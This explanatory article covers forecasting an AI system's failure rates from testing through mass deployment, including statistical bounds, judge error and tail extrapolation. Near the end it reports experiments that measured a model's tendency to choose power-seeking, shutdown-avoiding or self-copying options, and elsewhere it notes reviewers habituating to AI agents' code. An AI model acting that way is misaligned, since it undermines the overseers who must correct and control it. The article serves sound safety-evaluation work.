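# Forecasting how an AI system's risks change from prototype to wide deployment

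## What changes when an AI system leaves the prototype stage

Most AI systems begin as prototypes, early versions that a developer builds to test an idea and that few people outside the team use. If the results are good, the developer tests the system more thoroughly, lets a small group try it in a pilot, and then releases it, sometimes to millions of people. Forecasting how its risks will change means estimating, before each step, what harm the system will do after that step. A chatbot may give no dangerous answers in testing and still give several a day once the public has it, even if the testers made no mistakes and nobody changed the chatbot.

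A system's risk profile is a list of the ways it can cause harm, with estimates of how often each will happen and how bad it will be. For example, a hypothetical advice assistant is a chatbot that answers everyday questions about health, money and the law. Its risk profile might include wrong doses of medicine, invented legal deadlines and leaks of private information. The developer tries the assistant on 3,000 test prompts, then runs a pilot in which staff send it 10,000 requests a day, and plans a public launch at 10 million requests a day.

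Those request counts are the assistant's exposure, meaning the number of opportunities to fail. For a driverless car the exposure would be miles driven. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, for a stated definition of failure, and the definition can move the rate a long way. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 safety-related prompts to language models 100 times each. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, failed at a rate of 1,262 per 100,000 answers if only harmful answers counted. The rate was 7,821 if gibberish and failures to refuse counted too. (The prompts came from a safety benchmark, so neither rate describes ordinary use.)

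### Four sources of change

As a system matures, four things change: the amount of use, the people and places involved, the system itself, and its surroundings. They often change together, but each requires different evidence, so it helps to consider them separately.

Use can grow enormously. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and a year later its developer OpenAI passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Use can also grow faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. More use brings more failures even if everything else stays the same.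 *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can miss failures purely because real use involves orders of magnitude more queries, even when the test queries are of the same kind.

When an AI system leaves the prototype stage, the people who use it and the places where they use it usually change. Staff in a pilot know what the product is for and tend to share a language and an employer. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, OpenAI found, and relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Researchers call a difference between test conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

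The work a system receives can change even when its users stay the same, because people learn what it is good for and bring it different tasks. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in software that helps pathologists examine brain tissue. The pathologists may start to choose the slides that are hardest to judge by eye, so the software gets a more difficult mix than its developers trained it on.

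The system itself usually changes too. Developers replace the model with a newer version, connect it to tools such as web search or email, and let it do things it previously had to ask permission for. Human supervision is also part of the system in this sense, and it changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

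The cause is uncertain, because the agents' code may have improved and the study did not measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. A forecaster would want to know which it was, because fewer faults get through if the code is better and more get through if reviewers are habituated.

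New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and they do so more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Whether this shift from approving actions in advance to stepping in during the work is safer depends on how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it.

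The surroundings are everything outside the system that reacts to it or comes to rely on it. Fraudsters have much more reason to study a widely used product than a prototype. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports a case in which the FBI alleged that a man manipulated the AI summaries in Google's search results to support his claim to be an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Institutions also adapt. If a clinic closes its telephone line because an assistant now answers patients' questions, an outage that would have been a nuisance during the pilot leaves those patients with nobody to ask. The surroundings also include other copies of the same model, so there can be correlated failure, where one cause makes many copies or users fail together.

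### What each stage of development tests

NASA grades spacecraft components by Technology Readiness Level, a measure of how far a technology has developed. Lavin and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning, with ten levels from 0 (an idea) to 9 (a system in use). At the end of each level, a panel of reviewers either passes the technology or lists the work that remains. The panel grows from the head of the research team at Level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the system at Level 8.

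The last column of the table is an inference from Lavin and colleagues' descriptions of the work, because they did not arrange their levels around the four sources of change.

| Level | What the team does | Evidence it yields | Changes left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reads the literature, works out the mathematics | A reasoned idea and a research plan | All four |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Properties of the model in isolation | All four |
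| 2. Proof of principle | Runs the model in a simulated setting | Reproducible results under simulated conditions | All four, except where the simulation imitates them well |
| 3. System development | Turns research code into a sound prototype | Proof that the software runs as designed | All four |
| 4. Proof of concept | Tries real data from a possible application | Error counts on real inputs | Amount of use, system, surroundings; people only in part |
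| 5. Capability | Passes the technology from researchers to a product team | A check against the research requirements; colleagues' reactions | The same as at Level 4 |
| 6. Application development | Writes product-quality code; adds hostile inputs and data from new sources | Robustness to altered and unfamiliar inputs | Amount of use, surroundings; people and system in part |
| 7. Integration | Connects the model to the real product; runs critical scenarios | Behaviour of the whole system; comparisons between versions on a fixed dataset | Amount of use, surroundings; people in part |
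| 8. Mission-ready | Tests the final form under expected conditions | Behaviour on live inputs, at limited scale | Full amount of use, later versions, reactions from the surroundings |
| 9. Deployment | Monitors inputs, outputs and performance | Actual failures at the present scale | Further growth, the next version, slow changes in users and surroundings |

Level 8 comes closest to real use. Its tests include shadow testing, in which the system processes live requests but nobody acts on its answers, and canary testing, in which a small share of users get the new system before everyone else. Shadow testing is good at exposing unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot show how people respond to the answers because nobody sees them.

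Under the scheme, a system's level is that of its least mature part, so a well-tested chatbot with a hastily written payment tool counts as immature. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to Level 7 or earlier. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) write in the preprint of the same paper that teams usually take an existing model, adjust it on their own data and go straight to deployment, which skips Levels 5 to 7.

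The levels put the work in a sensible order, but they contain no probabilities. One system at Level 8 could fail once in a hundred uses and another once in ten million. The scheme does ask teams to quantify risk. In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, an earlier version of the framework, Lavin and Renard (2020) multiply the probability that a component fails by the component's value, scored from 1 to 10, but the team has to find that probability itself. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a medical review that graded studies on an adapted version of the levels, warns that the grades measure closeness to clinical use and are independent of scientific quality. Reaching a high level is evidence that a team has done certain tests, but a forecaster also needs to know the results and how much the system will be used.

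### The arithmetic of scale

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and people use it n times, the expected number of failures is

expected failures = p × n

The chance of seeing at least one failure takes one more step. Each use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all n of them pass without failure with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

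chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that the advice assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, and that the test prompts and the staff's questions resemble those of the public. The developer's evidence then looks like this:

| Stage | Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Staff pilot, one day | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
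| Staff pilot, 30 days | 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Public launch, one day | 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

About three out of four month-long pilots would end without a single dangerous answer, and the launch would then produce about ten a day. At a tenth of that volume, a million requests a day, there would still be an average of one a day, though by the second formula about 37% of days would have none. The pilot would have to run for 1,000 days to receive as many requests as the public sends on the first day. This launch is modest, since 10 million requests a day is one 250th of ChatGPT's message traffic in mid-2025.

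Longer testing helps, but it can still miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. The chance of the failure appearing at least once in that simulation is just under 10%.

Broadwater uses the expected-count formula to turn test results into incidents at a given volume, but calls it a first-order approximation that excludes correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour. However, the expected count is still correct when failures are correlated, as long as p is the right average. The formula for the chance of at least one failure is not, because it multiplies the probabilities as if uses were independent.

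The failure rate p is harder to forecast than the number of uses n, because a developer can plan for growth in use. The other three sources of change alter p, alter the damage each failure does, or add a kind of failure that was not on the list. If the public's questions are three times as likely as the staff's to draw a dangerous answer, the assistant will give 30 dangerous answers a day at launch instead of the 10 that the formulas predict from the staff's questions.

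### Forecasts and test results

A test result records what happened. "No dangerous answers in 3,000 prompts" describes one version of the assistant, one set of prompts and one way of judging the answers, and it remains true whatever the assistant does later. A forecast is a claim about what will happen under a stated plan, and much of its value comes from the fact that it can turn out to be wrong. For example, a forecast might be that if the company opens the service to the public at 10 million requests a day, with the same model as in the pilot and no new tools, the assistant will give between 5 and 40 dangerous answers a day during the first month.

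Forecasting from the result requires assumptions about all four sources of change, and the plan settles only some of them. The company decides which model to run, which tools to connect and how fast to admit new users, but not what people will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists world events, seasonal habits and new third-party tools among the reasons recent conversations can be a poor guide to later ones. A forecaster has to write down an assumption about each of these.

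The forecast applies only if the company follows the plan. If the company decides to connect the assistant to a payment service in the second week, it needs a new forecast first, and a month with 60 dangerous answers a day would not show that the original was wrong. If it keeps to the plan and admits the public in stages, it can compare the forecast with the number of dangerous answers at each stage before admitting more people.

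## Define the failure and estimate its rate from tests

Before estimating a failure rate, a developer has to decide which events count as failures, who or what will judge them, and what counts as one opportunity to fail. For the advice assistant, "dangerous answer" is too vague a definition. It clearly covers an answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller. It is less clear whether it covers an answer that gives the right dose but omits a warning about alcohol, or one that refuses to help somebody who describes a heart attack.

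A workable definition might be "an answer that would probably cause serious injury, or a loss of more than $1,000, if a typical user followed it". The refusal doesn't meet this definition because it contains no advice to follow, so the developer would need a separate count of failures to help.

The choice of definition can also change how two models compare. Broadwater's stress test gave these results for two models:

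| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma wrote almost no gibberish but often discussed a harmful request without refusing it, while GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. Broadwater counted an answer as a failure to refuse if it lacked an explicit refusal, even when it gave no harmful instructions. A company that considers such answers acceptable should use the top row.

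Projections to a larger volume also depend on how failure is defined. If GPT-OSS-20B received 10 million requests a day, all similar to the test prompts, it would produce about 126,000 failures a day under the narrowest definition and 782,000 under the widest.

### Failures per what?

A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure that produced it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for driverless cars. California has required companies to report disengagements, when a test car's automated system stops driving and a human takes over. The US road safety regulator collects crash reports. Both datasets help officials notice problems, but officials can't use either to rank companies by safety. Several crash reports may describe the same crash, and the crash counts aren't adjusted for miles driven.

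If one company's cars crash 20 times in 10 million miles and another's crash 5 times in 1 million miles, the second company has fewer crashes but a crash rate two and a half times as high. Even these rates may not be comparable, since one fleet may drive on quiet suburban roads and the other in a city centre. Lin and colleagues recommend first identifying the decision that the evidence has to support, then working out which events and which exposure, such as miles driven, to record. A developer that starts from whatever data it has may find that it never logged the exposure.

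Language models raise a similar problem, because a tester can count prompts, answers, conversations or users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

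When human experts attack a model and adjust each attempt based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts are not independent. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

The launch plan measures the advice assistant's exposure in requests, but the developer still needs a rule for counting failures when the assistant repeats the same wrong dose three times in one conversation. Counting all three answers suits a forecast of dangerous answers, but a forecast of injuries should count the conversation once.

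### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 test prompts and the judge finds no dangerous answers. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. A higher p makes a clean result less likely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

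(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists the number of trials without a failure needed for common limits: 29 for a rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

The assistant's 3,000 clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would give 10 dangerous answers a day in the staff pilot and 10,000 a day after the public launch. The true rate may be far lower, such as the one in a million supposed earlier, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean tests, or 300 days of the pilot without a dangerous answer. By similar reasoning, testing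 driverless cars for serious crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

The 95% limit of 1 in 1,000 means that if the true rate were higher, a test of 3,000 answers would find no dangerous ones less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 1,000, a claim that would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If the judge finds one dangerous answer in the 3,000, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

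Clean results are still useful for ruling out common failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass a 520-prompt test without any failures only 0.5% of the time. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it would pass 95% of the time, so a pass provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or zero.

Test prompts are often less independent than the formula assumes. Testers tend to write a few hundred templates and produce several variants of each, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 prompts were 10 variants each of 300 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 1,580 independent tests. The upper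 limit would rise to roughly 1.9 in 1,000, or 19,000 dangerous answers a day at launch. Kaur considers this correction an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the system will receive. If they are not, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

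When an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, the estimated risk depends on whether a failure sends it back to the start. Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, by starting it at each step in turn and recording whether it succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each step. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before the tests no longer ruled out, at 97.5% confidence, a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row. The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed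 at a step in real use than in the test.

### Why one answer per prompt can mislead

A language model usually picks each word at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. After seeing one refusal, a tester knows only that this probability is below 100%.

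Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test misses when it collects only one answer per query. They gave five models 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They first collected one answer per query, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per query with the usual randomness. A separate language model judged which answers were harmful.

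| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on single answers but differed by ten percentage points after repeated attempts. Some of the increase may come from the added randomness rather than the repetition, since Angell and colleagues changed both at once. The last column shows the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer, which is not the failure rate per attempt. A query that draws a harmful answer on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted there, although a user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal.

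Testing one answer to each of many prompts can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, as long as the tester uses the same settings as the product, but it can't show how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose one assistant fails once in 1,000 attempts on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, so both have the same average rate. Someone who asks the first assistant the same question 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, but repeating a question to the second makes no difference. The second may also be easier to fix, because its developer can look for the prompts that cause failures.

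For a fixed total number of answers, testing more prompts means collecting fewer answers to each. One answer to each of 3,000 prompts gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. A developer that wants to know both the average and the spread can ask many prompts once and a smaller number repeatedly. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but the failure rates in that study were several per cent, and rarer failures would need many more answers.

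Broadwater also argues that shallow testing hides differences between models. With three answers per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B had similar benchmark scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates under the widest definition were 19.5% and 7.8%. A difference in how the two tests graded answers seems the most likely reason for the gap between their results. The number of answers is unlikely to explain it, because three answers and a hundred at the same settings have the same expected failure rate. The benchmark gives half credit for a failure to refuse, but Gemma's longer test would still score only about 0.88 under that rule.

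The failure rate can also depend on the model's randomness setting. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time with randomness set to zero and about 3% of the time at a fairly high setting, so a test at zero would overstate the failure rate of a product that runs at the higher setting. The setting made little difference for the other three models.

### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

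Ten thousand answers per prompt is too many for most test programmes, and nearly all of them are harmless. Importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating the rates of rare events, reduces the number needed. The tester makes a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more readily, samples from the copy, and then corrects the estimate for the copy's higher failure rate.

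The correction gives each harmful answer a weight. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the exact answer x to a certain prompt, and q(x) the probability that the copy gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the copy, the estimate is

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the k answers

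For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the copy is 1,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, so it gives one once in 10 attempts. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. These weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

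The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the copy has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original could give. The copy's probability of giving x determines how often x turns up, and the weight divides by that same probability, so the two cancel. The tester also has to know the exact probability that each model gives x. Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so outsiders could not use their method on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

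An unbiased method can still give a poor estimate on a single run. If the original has a kind of failure that the copy rarely produces, most runs will miss it and underestimate the failure rate, while an occasional run will greatly overestimate it. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the copy close to the original and choosing the candidate whose estimates they expected to vary least between runs.

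Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They could check this only for queries where ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For one query, the method estimated Phi-4's rate at about 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible amount of ordinary sampling to confirm.

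The savings let Angell and colleagues test 25 rewordings of nearly every query. Small changes in wording sometimes moved the probability by several orders of magnitude, from about one in a million to 19% for one query to Phi-4. The estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see, so a forecaster needs estimates for many wordings before extrapolating to untested queries.

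In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a newer method that samples only from the original model, without the copy. They pause the model at intervals while it writes and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They continue more of the promising ones and fewer of the rest, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, although poor groups make it less precise. If the developer later changes its definition of failure, it can reuse the same answers, whereas a copy built to produce one kind of failure may miss another. Forming good groups still requires access to the model's internals.

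Reweighting can also help a developer decide which real answers to check. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Each day, Pinterest samples more of the content that its software rates as risky, then gives that content less weight in the calculation. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone. The advice assistant's developer could likewise check more of the pilot's questions about medicines, as long as every other question still had some chance of being selected.

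### Errors by the judge

Test programmes produce too many answers for people to read, so the judge is usually another language model. It makes two kinds of mistake: it flags harmless answers and passes harmful ones. If it catches a share r of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless answers, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

When failures are rare, nearly every answer is harmless, so even a small f can produce far more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose the advice assistant gives 10 dangerous answers among 10 million in a day. A judge that catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 will flag 9 dangerous answers and about 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust their judge's instructions mainly to reduce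 false alarms.

The formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval, for language-model judges in general. It works well when failures are fairly common, but in the example the developer would have to know f almost perfectly. If it believed that f was 0.09% when the real figure was 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be about 1,100 dangerous answers a day instead of 10. Testing the judge on 10,000 harmless answers would not measure f precisely enough, because 10 false alarms would be compatible with any f between about 0.05% and 0.18%. It would be better for people to read the roughly 10,000 flagged answers, which is a lot of work but far less than reading all 10 million.

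Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of queries with only harmless answers would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. This could explain some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found. It probably does not explain most of it, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, although it may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

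Broadwater checked the judge by reading 100 of its decisions, chosen at random from more than 72,000. Even if all 100 were correct, the judge's error rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is more than twice the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers.

Missed failures are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look at an answer the judge passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions for customers, found that its judge detected only about 18 to 22% of failure patterns. It also notes that the correction formula cannot recover the true rate when such a judge reports no failures.

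Poor detection also weakens the limit from a clean test. If the judge catches a share r of failures, the upper limit becomes about 3/(n × r). If the judge catches only one dangerous answer in five, the assistant's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 200 after 3,000 clean tests, or 50,000 dangerous answers a day at launch. To estimate r, the developer needs people to label a set of answers that includes real failures, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

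## Extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in tests

After 3,000 clean tests, the advice assistant could still give as many as 10,000 dangerous answers a day at launch. The developer could narrow that range by running more tests. It can also learn more from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which shows how close the prompt came to producing a dangerous answer. The prompts that came closest give some idea of how bad the worst requests at launch will be.

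Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from about a century of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applies it to language models.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The paper's main technique, the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries people will send after release. It has five steps:

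1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries get higher scores.
3. Rank the queries by score and estimate how rare each score is. In a test of m queries, about i/(m + 1) of all queries should score higher than the i-th highest. This share is the survival probability, S.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: log S = a × score + b.
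5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

A score that only one query in n exceeds has a survival probability of 1/n, so log S is −log n. Solving the equation of the line for the score gives

score = −(log n + b)/a

and the matching elicitation probability is p = e^(−e^(−score)). (The paper prints the formula for the score with a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)

Converting to scores helps because a straight line through the probabilities would soon pass 100%. The score can rise without limit as p approaches 100%.

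Extreme value theory also gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. Under one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a straight line at high scores. The paper's case for this pattern is an analogy between training a model and searching more queries for the worst one, since both are kinds of optimisation. In training, the logarithm of the model's error falls fairly steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises, and the search might follow a similar rule. This is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show whether it fits.

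Suppose the assistant's line gives the 1-in-100 request an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the 1-in-1,000 request one in 10,000 (10^−4). Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of a third. Equal steps in the score multiply −log p by the same amount, so it falls by another third each time requests become ten times rarer:

| How rare the request is | −log p | Chance of a dangerous answer |
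|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 | 16% |

On this line, the ten riskiest prompts in a test of 3,000 would have elicitation probabilities between about 1 in 88,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the developer sampled one answer to each, all ten answers would almost certainly be safe. Measuring probabilities this small by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of answers per prompt, so the developer would need importance sampling or a substitute that takes less computation. The line uses only the ten riskiest prompts, so the developer could also save effort by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among them.

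### Three measures of risk

The paper uses the line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries in a deployment. For the assistant's first day, it is about 16% (the last row of the table). This measure matters most if somebody might find the worst query and repeat it, because ten attempts at 16% give an 83% chance of at least one dangerous answer.

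Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the developer finds the point where the line crosses the threshold. The assistant's line reaches 1% at about the 1-in-51,000 request, so roughly 200 of the 10 million daily requests would each have more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

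aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for the probability of at least one failure, adapted to queries with different probabilities of failure. The paper estimates it by simulating a deployment. The simulation draws queries at random, using the measured probabilities for common levels of risk and the line for levels too rare to appear in the test.

Averaging along the assistant's line gives 1.3 dangerous answers per million requests, or about 13 a day at launch, so the aggregate risk for one day is practically 100%. About four-fifths of those answers would come from the riskiest 1 in 3,000 requests, but a test of 3,000 prompts would include only about one such request.

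The forecasts are sensitive to the slope. If the 1-in-1,000 request had an elicitation probability of about 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for the 1-in-a-million request would fall from 6.5% to 1.3%, and the expected number of dangerous answers from 13 a day to 3.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to draw out instructions. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two versions of Claude and their base models.

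They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit. The log-normal fit applies a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its predictions about the riskiest ones.

| Result | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
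| Aggregate risk: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50 and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

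Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the Gumbel-tail method's log error by 0.68, but the log-normal fit's by only 0.08.

Most of these experiments calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, or a key word within it, as a stand-in for the chance of a harmful answer. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it misses the many other ways the model could word the same information. Angell and colleagues present their less computationally demanding estimates of harm as a remedy for this weakness.

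In a smaller experiment, the researchers also sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. When they forecast the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries, the average log error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47 when they assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. However, with 100 to 500 answers per query, they could detect only fairly large probabilities, which left less room for large errors.

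Angell and colleagues checked their own estimates in a similar way. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the prediction closely matched the result. This was an easy test, because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and both consisted of rewordings of the same queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also covers misaligned actions, which go against what the developer intends. Companies often adapt a model to their business with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and an unusual prompt might cause bad behaviour. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere.

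For the worst system prompt, the average log error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. For the share of system prompts that would make it the more likely choice, they were 1.05 and 4.10. The advantage over the log-normal fit mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged each system prompt's results over ten questions. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act.

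The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests. The assistant's first day would be more than 3,000 times the size of its 3,000-prompt test, and its first month would be 100,000 times the size. The method also gives a single number with no range, so the developer would have to estimate the uncertainty separately.

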